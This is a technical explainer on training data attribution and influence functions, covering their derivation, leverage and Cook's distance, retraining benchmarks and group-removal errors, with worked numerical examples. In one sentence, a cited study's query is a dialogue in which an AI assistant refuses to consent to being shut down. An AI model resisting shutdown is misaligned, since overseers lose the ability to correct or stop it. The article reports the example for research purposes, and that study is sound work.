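# Predicting how a trained model would change if its training examples were reweighted

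## What is being predicted, and the terms needed

During training, an algorithm adjusts a machine learning model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) until the model does well on a large collection of examples, such as images or documents. The result depends on how much each example counted. Training data attribution is the task of estimating how much each training example contributed to something the finished model does. It starts from a counterfactual question: what would this model do if certain examples had counted more, less, or not at all?

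The direct way to find out is to change the data and train the model again. This is feasible for a small model but not for a large language model, as a short calculation below shows, so researchers use a shortcut from statistics. They work out how fast the trained model's parameters would respond to a very slight change in one example's weight, and extrapolate from that rate.

### From data weights to a measured quantity

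Most models learn by minimising an average loss. The loss on an example is a number that grows as the model does worse on it; for a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Let there be $N$ training examples, let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters together, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on example $i$. Each example also has a data weight $w_i$, the factor by which training multiplies its loss. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

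$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 2 has the same effect on this sum as a second copy. For small changes, it is easier to keep the average unchanged and add a small multiple of one example's loss, $\epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. This is equivalent to setting $w_i = 1 + N\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example and $\epsilon = +1/N$ duplicates it. The factor $1/N$ doesn't need to change when an example is removed, because rescaling the whole sum doesn't change which $\theta$ minimizes it.

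*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline from data to behaviour. The first step is to choose weights $w$ for the training examples. A learning algorithm $A$, which includes the architecture, the learning rate and every other training choice, then produces trained parameters $A(w)$. Finally, a measurement function $\phi$ reduces the trained model to a single number, the measured quantity. Attribution tries to predict $f(w) = \phi(A(w))$ without running $A$ again. The input or output under study is called the query. For example, the query might be a question and the model's reply, and the measured quantity might be the log-probability of that reply. Terms vary between papers. For example, *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the measured quantity the target function.

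A toy model has one parameter $\theta$, which summarises three training numbers, 1, 2 and 6, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on each number $x$. The best $\theta$ is the weighted mean, which is 3 when all weights are 1. The query is a new number, 4, and the measured quantity is the loss on it, which is 0.5 when $\theta$ is 3. Giving the 6 a weight of 2 raises $\theta$ to 3.75 and lowers the loss on the query to about 0.03. Removing the 6 lowers $\theta$ to 1.5 and raises that loss to about 3.1. Influence is the derivative of the measured quantity (or of the parameters) with respect to $\epsilon$. The 6 has negative influence here because giving it more weight reduces the loss on the query. When the measured quantity is a loss, helpful examples have negative influence.

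In this example, one line of arithmetic gives $f(w)$ for any new set of weights $w$. The same holds for linear regression, the case Ilyas and Engstrom use. A neural network has no such formula, so computing $f(w)$ for each new $w$ requires another training run.

An "example" can be a whole document, but Deng and colleagues also list work that attributes behaviour to single tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), groups of examples, and entire domains such as web pages or code. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, reweighting it slightly, and replacing one data mixture with another. Removal and replacement are finite jumps from one trained model to another, while reweighting concerns a slope at the present weights. They warn that an estimate made for one of these changes does not justify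 conclusions about another. The shortcut computes the slope, but people mostly want to know about the jumps, so much of its usefulness depends on how well the slope approximates them.

### Gradient and Hessian

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. At $\theta = 3$ in the toy case, the slopes of the three losses are 2, 1 and −3. They add up to zero, which makes 3 the minimum. Removing the 6 removes the slope of −3, so the remaining slopes add up to 3, and $\theta$ must decrease until they add up to zero again.

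How far it comes down depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Each loss in the toy case has a curvature of 1, so the two remaining losses have a total curvature of 2. Dividing the slope of 3 by this total gives a move of 1.5. With the same slope, a more sharply curved loss would give a smaller move.

With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix called the Hessian. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $j$ changes as parameter $k$ moves. The loss rises steeply in some directions, because a step that way worsens the fit to many examples at once, and hardly rises in other, flatter directions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, interpret the inverse of this matrix as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one. If the gradient of the removed example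 lies along a flat direction, the rest of the data offers little resistance and the parameters move further.

The Hessian is far too large to store, let alone invert, for a model with 32 billion parameters. It has one row and one column per parameter, which gives about $10^{21}$ entries.

### Why nobody retrains once per example

Leave-one-out retraining means training again without one example and comparing the result with the original model. It is the simplest standard for what an example contributed. Koh and Liang call it "prohibitively slow", and it is even less practical for a modern corpus.

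The Allen Institute for AI has published both the data and the running times of its Olmo 3 language models, so the time and money needed to retrain one of them once per document can be estimated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents. The first phase of training for the version with 32 billion parameters took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. That is roughly 977,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.95 million dollars at the paper's assumed price of two dollars an hour. Repeating this phase once for each document would occupy the same cluster for about 470 million years and cost some 7.6 quadrillion dollars. Even these estimates are too low, because a careful comparison would need several runs per document to account for the fact that two runs on identical data can produce different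 models.

Retraining the model to measure the effect of each document is impractical because there are too many documents. A large laboratory could afford to measure the effect of each source this way. The training mix has six sources, including web pages, academic PDFs and code, and six more runs, each leaving out one source, would cost about 12 million dollars.

Retraining is much faster for small image models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, in 17 seconds on one GPU, and could train 40,000 such models a day on a machine with eight GPUs. If a run on the full set takes twice as long, leave-one-out retraining for every image would take that machine two or three days. This is why so much of the evidence on attribution methods comes from small models. Checks on language models are much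 scarcer and take more compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to how language models generalise grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its attributions.

### The linear datamodeling score

Anyone who proposes a shortcut has to show that its predictions agree with real retraining. The usual measure of agreement is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it. For a given query, LDS tests predictions about the effect of removing many training examples at once, which takes far fewer training runs than removing each example separately.

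1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the measured quantity for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Rank the subsets by the recorded values and again by the predictions, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders.

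The average over many queries is the method's LDS. A value of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, 0 means the predicted order was unrelated to the real one, and a negative value means the predicted order tended towards the reverse.

The third step treats contributions as additive, so the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. For an influence function, an example's score is its influence divided by $N$, which is the first-order estimate of what its presence adds to the measured quantity. Summing the scores of the examples that stayed gives the same ranking as subtracting the scores of those that left, because the total over the whole training set is the same for every subset.

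Five retrained models are too few for a real test but enough to show the arithmetic. The losses below are invented.

| Subset | Actual loss on the query | Rank | Predicted loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 2 | 2.11 | 2 |
| B | 2.14 | 4 | 2.12 | 3 |
| C | 2.07 | 1 | 2.08 | 1 |
| D | 2.20 | 5 | 2.15 | 5 |
| E | 2.12 | 3 | 2.13 | 4 |

The predicted ranking swaps B and E and is otherwise correct. Spearman's formula for $m$ items without ties is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The correlation is high even though the predicted losses spread over only 0.07 and the actual ones over 0.13, because it uses only the order of the losses.

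Park and colleagues report that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice, and that the same models can be reused for every query. They also describe problems with older ways of testing. Inspecting the top-ranked examples is subjective, and it can mislead in vision because an image that looks like the query may have had little effect on the prediction. Leave-one-out effects are a proper standard, but they take too much computation to obtain at scale. A method's success at a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend too much on the details of that task.

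The idea of predicting outcomes from random subsets comes from the datamodels work. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear function that takes the list of training examples included and predicts the margin by which a classifier prefers the correct label. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outcomes. This is strong evidence that adding up individual contributions can work, at least for image classifiers of this kind and subsets drawn in the same way. Park and colleagues treat such a fit as an oracle, which predicts very well but may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs to build. The LDS requires retraining only to score the predictions, so the method being tested can work from one trained model or a few.

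### Origins in statistics

The mathematics is older than machine learning's interest in it. In the 1970s statisticians were asking how much a conclusion could owe to a few odd observations. Frank Hampel, a founder of robust statistics, gave the question an exact form in his 1974 paper on the influence curve. Suppose an estimate $T$ depends on a distribution of data $F$, and mix into $F$ a small share $\epsilon$ of data located at the single point $x$. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which the estimate starts to move,

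$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ stands for data concentrated at $x$. For the mean, this comes to $x$ minus the mean and grows without limit as $x$ moves away. For the median it stays bounded, and this is the precise sense in which the median is the more robust of the two.

In his 1977 work on influential observations in regression, R. Dennis Cook measured how far a fitted line moves when one data point is removed. The third dataset in a quartet that Francis Anscombe constructed a few years earlier shows why this matters. Ten of its eleven points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.35. The eleventh sits well above that line and pulls the fitted slope up to 0.5. A statistician who looked only at the fitted line would describe a trend that none of the other ten points follow.

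A third strand began with the jackknife, which measures uncertainty by refitting a model many times, each time without one observation, to see how much the answer varies. The infinitesimal jackknife replaces the refits with a derivative with respect to the data weights. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) traces it to work by Jaeckel in 1972 and describes it as a historical precursor of cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of judging a model by refitting it to altered data. Leaving out $k$ observations sets $k$ weights to 0, and a bootstrap sample weights each observation by the number of times it was drawn. Because both methods only change the weights, one linear approximation at the original fit can replace all the refits.

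Koh and Liang brought these tools to modern machine learning in 2017, using the formula from Cook's later work with Sanford Weisberg. The formula had been kept out of the field because it needed second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and because the theory behind it assumed a smooth loss with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang showed how to compute influence from gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector, without writing out the Hessian, and applied the method to image classifiers, including convolutional neural networks. They used it to debug models, find errors in datasets, and make invisible changes to training images that caused a network to misclassify particular test images.

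### Explaining a model by its data

Most interpretability researchers look inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. In circuit analysis, they break a network into units and small groups of connected units and work out what each computes. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) call this a bottom-up approach and note that it is typically applied to small, simplified architectures. They prefer to start with a behaviour of interest in a large model and look for the training sequences that contributed to it. One of their queries is a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. We cannot tell from the reply alone whether the model combined memorised passages or drew on something more general, since either could produce the same words.

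Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of that work for a wider audience, explains how the training data can help to tell these apart. If the model were splicing, the most influential sequences should contain statements nearly identical to those in the reply. Sequences that share only a theme with the reply would be a sign of higher-level concepts.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most work on circuits establishes which computations a model performs but not why they developed during training. Attribution can only partly explain why. A list of influential documents does not show what the network learned to compute from them. Matlin and colleagues also point out that a readable pattern in such a list is still a hypothesis, because shared vocabulary, a common source or a similar structure of argument can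 all produce the same score.

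## How the optimum moves when one example's weight changes

When one example's weight changes, the weighted loss gradients at the old minimum no longer sum to zero, so the minimum shifts to where they do. The influence formula gives the initial direction and rate of that shift as the weight changes, using only quantities computed at the old minimum.

### Deriving the formula

Let $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ be the average loss, $\theta^*$ its minimum and $H$ its Hessian there. Adding $\epsilon$ times the loss on example $m$ gives a new optimum for each value of $\epsilon$. The optimal parameters, viewed as a function of this weight, are the response function:

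$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta).$$

The influence of example $m$ on the parameters is the slope of this function at $\epsilon = 0$. Four steps lead to it.

1. The gradient is zero at a minimum. This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so $\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$.
2. Differentiate that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, which appears both as a multiplier and inside $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. The result is $\left[\nabla^2 J + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 \ell_m\right]\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_m = 0$, with every derivative of the losses taken at $\theta^*(\epsilon)$.
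3. Set $\epsilon = 0$. The bracket reduces to $H$, which leaves $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*)$.
4. Multiply both sides by the inverse of $H$:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*).$$

The left side of step 3 is the rate at which the slope of the average loss changes as the parameters move. It has to offset the slope that the extra weight adds. The minus sign means that more weight on an example moves the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss.

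The chain rule carries this over to a measured quantity $f(\theta)$, such as the loss on a query. The influence on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_m(\theta^*),$$

and the predicted change from removing the example is this number times $-1/N$.

Koh and Liang reach the same formula by expanding the zero-gradient condition in a Taylor series and dropping the small terms, and they describe the argument as not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses the implicit function theorem instead. Under the assumptions below, the theorem guarantees that, for $\epsilon$ near zero, there is a single differentiable response function passing through $\theta^*$. Bae, Ng and colleagues count a reduction in weight as positive $\epsilon$, so their formula has no minus sign.

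Koh and Liang show what the training gradient and the inverse Hessian each contribute, using logistic regression, a linear classifier, to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the factor for how badly the model fits a training image, they overestimated the influence of many images. An image the model already fits well has almost no gradient, so changing its weight hardly matters. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative inner product. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

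### What each assumption is for

Differentiating the zero-gradient condition requires second derivatives, so the loss has to be smooth. Koh and Liang tested a non-smooth case, a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier with loss $\max(0, 1-s)$, where $s$ is the margin in favour of the correct label. This loss is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. The Hessian therefore reflects only the penalty on large parameters, and the formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing an example. Koh and Liang then kept the same trained parameters but computed the influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss. Over the 100 most influential training points, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a much rounder version.

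The optimum also has to be unique. If several parameter settings minimize the objective at a given $\epsilon$, the optimum is not well defined, and retraining may lead to a different minimum from the one the formula describes.

Step 4 requires the Hessian to have an inverse, which it does if it is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is positive in every direction. Inverting the Hessian involves dividing by these curvatures, so a flat direction would mean dividing by zero. In handwritten digit datasets, for example, some corner pixels are black in every training image, so their coefficients have no effect on the training loss. L2 regularisation gives these directions some curvature by adding a small multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. A positive definite Hessian at one point does not rule out minima elsewhere.

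Finally, training must have converged, because step 1 assumes the gradient is zero. If it isn't, further training would move the parameters even with the data unchanged, and the difference from a retrained model would include this movement as well as the effect of removing the example.

A strongly convex loss has curvature above some positive constant everywhere, so it has a unique optimum and a positive definite Hessian. Neural network losses usually violate several of these conditions, so the formula needs a different interpretation for neural networks.

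### One solve per query

The order of multiplication does not affect the value of $\mathcal{I}_f(m)$, but it has a large effect on the cost. Someone who starts from the training side has to compute $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_m$ for each of the $N$ examples. It is much cheaper to start from the query:

$$s = H^{-1}\,\nabla f(\theta^*), \qquad \mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\,s^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

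This works because the Hessian is symmetric. Each query needs only one inverse-Hessian-vector product, $s$, followed by one gradient and one dot product per training example. For a model trained on 55,000 images, this means solving one system of equations per query instead of 55,000.

Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages over retraining. One solve estimates how every training example affected a single query, whereas retraining without one example shows how that example affected every query. Researchers usually have a few queries and many candidate examples, so they need fewer solves than retraining runs. With few examples and many queries, starting from the training examples would take less computation.

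Even one solve is difficult for a large model. Koh and Liang note that forming and inverting the Hessian for $p$ parameters takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations. They use iterative methods to avoid this.

### The mean of four numbers

If the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the optimum is their mean, 4. At the optimum, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. Each loss has curvature 1, so the Hessian of the average loss is also 1, and the influence of the 10 on $\theta$ is $-(-6)/1 = 6$. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the formula predicts a shift of $-1.5$, to 2.5. The true shift is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

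The whole response function is available here, because setting the gradient to zero gives $\theta - 4 + \epsilon(\theta - 10) = 0$, and so

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = 4 + \frac{6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

The influence formula replaces this curve with the straight line $4 + 6\epsilon$.

| Data weight of the 10 | $\epsilon$ | Predicted optimum | Actual optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | −0.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
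| 0.6 | −0.10 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.4 | +0.10 | 4.60 | 4.55 |
| 2 (duplicated) | +0.25 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

The line predicts a shift of −1.5 for removing the 10 and +1.5 for duplicating it, but the actual shifts are −2 and +1.2. They differ because the formula uses the curvature from before the change. Summed rather than averaged over the examples, the slope to offset is 6 and the curvature of the four losses is 4, so the formula gives a shift of size 6/4 = 1.5. After the 10 is removed, the remaining three losses have a total curvature of 3, so the actual shift has size 6/3 = 2.

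The estimate should be exact when a change to the training data leaves the curvature the same, as it does if the 10 becomes a 6. Koh and Liang treat an edit to a training example as moving its weight from the old version to the new one, so the formula uses the new gradient minus the old one instead of a single gradient. Here the example's gradient at 4 changes from −6 to −2, so the predicted shift is $-\tfrac{1}{4}(-2+6) = -1$. This matches the true shift, since the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3.

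### Leverage

One division corrects the estimate for removal. The 10 accounts for a quarter of the total curvature, and $-1.5/(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}) = -2$, the true shift. In linear regression, this share generalises to the leverage of an example. Let example $i$ have a vector of inputs $x_i$ and an observed value $y_i$, let $e_i$ be its residual (the observed value minus the fitted one), and let $A = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$ be the total curvature under the same halved squared error. Its leverage is

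$$h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i.$$

The influence formula predicts that removing the example changes the parameters by $-A^{-1}x_i e_i$. The exact change $\delta$ has to satisfy $(A - x_i x_i^\top)\,\delta = -x_i e_i$, because the example takes its own curvature with it. Since $(A - x_i x_i^\top)A^{-1}x_i = (1 - h_i)\,x_i$, the solution is

$$\delta = -\frac{A^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

This is the influence estimate divided by one minus the leverage. For a mean, every $x_i$ is 1, $A$ is $N$, and each leverage is $1/N$.

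Leverage is also the amount an example's fitted value rises when its observed value rises by one unit. In the list of four numbers, raising the 10 by one unit raises the mean by a quarter, so its leverage is 1/4. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs, so an example can have high leverage and still lie exactly on the fitted line. The leverages in a regression sum to the number of parameters $p$, so their average is $p/N$. The influence formula is therefore accurate for a typical example when the examples far outnumber the parameters, but it can be far off for an example with unusual inputs.

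In Anscombe's third dataset, the stray point has a leverage of about 0.24. The influence formula predicts that removing it lowers the fitted slope from 0.50 to 0.38, but the line through the other ten points has a slope of 0.35. Dividing the predicted change by 0.76, which is one minus the leverage, corrects the error.

High leverage can also hide a poor fit, because the fitted line moves towards the example. An example's residual is $(1-h_i)$ times the residual it would have had if left out. The 10 has a residual of 6 from the mean of 4, which includes it, and 8 from the mean of 2, which leaves it out, and 6 is three quarters of 8. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses this classical identity in studying attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Such attacks exploit the gap between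 an example's loss when it is in the training set and when it is left out. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the paper shows that the expected gap is, to leading order, proportional to the example's leverage times its squared error under the true model.

### Cook's distance

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the residual and the leverage into a single measure of what an observation contributes to a fit. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when observation $i$ is removed, and divides by $p$ times the estimated noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Substituting the exact change gives

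$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,\hat\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

With the four numbers, removing the 10 shifts every fitted value by 2, so the squared changes add up to 16. The squared residuals add up to 50, which gives a noise variance of $50/3$. Dividing 16 by this variance gives a Cook's distance of 0.96. The distance for the 1 is only 0.24, although all four numbers have the same leverage. Anscombe's stray point has a distance of about 1.4, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 1 as large. Penn State's regression lesson *Influential Points* distinguishes outliers, whose observed values are far from the prediction, from high-leverage observations, which have unusual combinations of inputs. A point usually needs to be somewhat of an outlier and have some leverage to have a large Cook's distance.

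When the query is the training example itself and the loss is squared error, the influence formula predicts that removing the example raises its loss by $e_i^2 h_i$. This is Cook's distance without the constants and the $(1-h_i)^2$ correction. The predicted rise in an example's own loss is called its self-influence, and Koh and Liang used it to look for mislabelled emails. They flipped a random 10% of the labels in a spam dataset with 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on it. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the dataset sooner than checking those with the highest training loss first or checking at random.

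Another experiment by Koh and Liang shows how much a few examples with rare inputs can matter. They predicted hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients from 127 features. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Influence revealed the cause, since for one misclassified child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The learned coefficients did not reveal it, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. In a linear regression, if a feature were present in only four examples, their average leverage would be at least 1/4.

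### Comparisons with retraining in convex models

In 2017 Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with real leave-one-out retraining. They trained an L2-regularised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to distinguish all ten digits. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified and computed every training image's influence on the loss on that test image. Then they took the 500 training images with the largest influence, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, although for this model they published a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. They also say the trend held for other test images. Because they chose the 500 images by predicted influence, the test could not have revealed images whose large effect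 the formula had missed.

Bae and colleagues later removed randomly chosen examples instead. They trained regularised logistic regressions on two small medical datasets, one about cancer and one about diabetes, and retrained each model 20 times, leaving out a different example each time. They split the discrepancy between the influence estimates and retraining into five sources, and found that all five were small.

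These models satisfy the assumptions of the derivation. The regularised loss is strongly convex, so retraining from any starting point leads to the same optimum, and standard optimisers can get very close to it. The difference between two fully trained models is then due only to the missing example, not to random variation between runs. The remaining error comes from approximating a curve with a straight line, and it is small when one example among thousands has little leverage.

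A Newton step corrects part of this error by using the curvature after the removal. It fits a quadratic to the loss on the remaining data and moves to the quadratic's minimum. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trace its use in attribution to Daryl Pregibon's 1981 work and note that it is exact for quadratic losses, such as least squares. It is only approximate for logistic regression, because the curvature changes with the parameters.

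Earlier guarantees for both methods required strong convexity over the entire parameter space. Unregularized logistic regression lacks this because its curvature shrinks as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume enough curvature and smoothness only near the point that the Newton step reaches. They apply their result to logistic regression with Gaussian inputs and many more examples than parameters. When one example is removed at random, the typical error of the Newton step is of order $p/N^2$, and that of the influence estimate is of order $p^{3/2}/N^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The removal shifts the parameters by order $\sqrt{p}/N$, so the relative error of the influence estimate is of order $p/N$, the same as the average leverage.

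The error becomes visible when there are not many more examples than parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression to tell trucks from cars, with 2,048 input features and 9,600 images. They added a test image to the training data with the wrong label and estimated how removing it would change the model's output on that same image. Over many such images, the influence formula tended to underestimate the change. Dividing by one minus the leverage brought the predictions much closer to the real effects. For logistic regression, the leverage is

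$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $A$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss. The correction needs only one more product with the inverse Hessian per example and no retraining. It turns the influence estimate for a single removal into a full Newton step, but when several examples leave together, their effects on the curvature can interact.

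## Removing many examples at once

Questions about training data usually concern groups, such as one website, one annotator's labels or every document on a topic. The influence formula extends to a group $S$ with no new computation. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ for every member at once adds up their gradients, so the predicted change in a measured quantity $f$ is

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\mathcal{I}_f(i).$$

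Deng and colleagues note that work on removing groups of examples often assumes that each example contributes the same amount regardless of which others are removed with it. This additivity comes from a linear approximation, and the actual effects of retraining may not be additive.

### Why the sum goes wrong

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. The formula predicts that removing the 3 raises the mean by 0.25 and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, so the summed prediction for removing both is −1.25. The mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5, twice as large. Even the exact effects of the single removals, +0.33 and −2, add up to only −1.67, because each is calculated with three numbers remaining, and removing both leaves only two.

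Near-duplicates can make the gap much wider. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient $\theta$ for a rare feature that only two training examples have. The two are copies of each other, with no other features and an observed value of 1. With a light penalty on large coefficients, the part of the summed loss that involves $\theta$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2 + 0.05\,\theta^2.$$

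With both copies in the training set, the loss is minimized at $\theta = 0.952$. Removing one copy moves the minimum only to 0.909, so either copy looks almost irrelevant. Removing both leaves only the penalty, and $\theta$ falls to 0. The influence formula predicts a shift of −0.023 for removing either copy and −0.045 for removing both, which is about one twenty-first of the true shift of −0.952.

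Adding the effects of removing each example alone can also overestimate the effect of removing them together. Suppose a line is fitted to two points with different inputs, with a light penalty on the slope and none on the intercept. Removing either point reduces the slope to zero, because a flat line fits the remaining point perfectly. Removing both points also gives a slope of zero, so the sum of the two individual effects on the slope is twice the actual change.

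### The Newton step for a group

A Newton step uses the curvature of the data that remain. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss at the old optimum, $A$ the Hessian of the summed loss including any penalty, and $A_S$ the part of $A$ that comes from the group. The two estimates of the parameter shift are

$$\text{influence: } A^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i, \qquad \text{Newton step: } (A-A_S)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i.$$

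The gradients of the 3 and the 10 are 1 and −6, which sum to −5. Dividing by the original curvature of 4 gives −1.25. The Newton step divides by the remaining curvature of 2 and gives −2.5, the true shift. For the two copies, the Newton step divides by 0.1 instead of 2.1 and is also exact. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) bounds the Newton step's error for convex losses that are not quadratic. The bound grows with the square of the group's size and shrinks with the cube of the smallest curvature.

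Newton steps take more computation than influence calculations because the matrix $A - A_S$ is different for every group. An influence calculation solves one system per query and then scores any number of groups by addition. With Newton steps, 500 groups require 500 solves, and for a large model each solve requires many more passes through the network to compute products with the new Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins say this is why Newton steps are rare at scale. If each example adds only a low-rank matrix to the Hessian, as in logistic regression, the Woodbury identity can update the old inverse for a small group, which takes less computation than inverting the new Hessian from scratch.

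### Good rankings and wrong sizes

Koh, Ang and colleagues tried to make the influence formula fail. They trained regularised logistic regressions on five datasets, each with between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples, and built 1,700 groups from each dataset, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Most groups contained examples that shared a feature value, cluster or class, or that all had high influence on the same test point. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

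The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. The formula generally underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

Predictions with such errors can still rank groups correctly, as they do for the mean. Removing $k$ of $N$ numbers shifts their mean by $N/(N-k)$ times the summed prediction. This factor is the same for every group of $k$ numbers, so the predicted order of those groups is correct. Koh and colleagues prove a weaker result for copies of a single example. The actual effect on a test prediction lies between the predicted effect and a multiple of it, and the multiple grows as regularisation weakens. In the example with two copies, the true shift is 21 times the prediction when the penalty has a curvature of 0.1, and 3 times when it has a curvature of 1.

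They also construct cases where the correlation breaks down, so the high values depend partly on the datasets. The range of group sizes probably raised the correlation too. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and a method can get much of the order right just by predicting larger effects for larger groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins later found that in a classifier trained on real images of cats and dogs, groups chosen by different rules had different ratios of actual to predicted effect, and the influence formula put them in the wrong order.

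A correct ranking is enough for some purposes. Koh and colleagues compared the influence of the crowdworkers who wrote a dataset of sentence pairs, and found that it was unrelated to how many examples each had contributed. They concluded that anyone collecting such data should prioritize the quality of the examples over their number.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins extend the leverage correction to groups. They divide each member's influence by one minus its leverage, add up the results and call the sum a rescaled influence function. It is still additive. For the mean and the two copies, it equals the sum of the exact effects of removing each member alone.

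| Estimate of the shift | Removing the 3 and the 10 | Removing both copies |
|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −1.25 | −0.045 |
| Rescaled influence | −1.67 | −0.087 |
| One Newton step | −2.50 | −0.952 |
| Retraining | −2.50 | −0.952 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence on logistic regressions trained on images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, either at random or in coherent groups. Rescaled influence nearly always agreed with the Newton step and with retraining, while ordinary influence usually underestimated the change. The difference between the two influence estimates was greatest when the model had many features relative to the number of examples and little regularisation. Rescaled influence was less accurate on the sounds, and on movie reviews when they kept only a small part of the training set.

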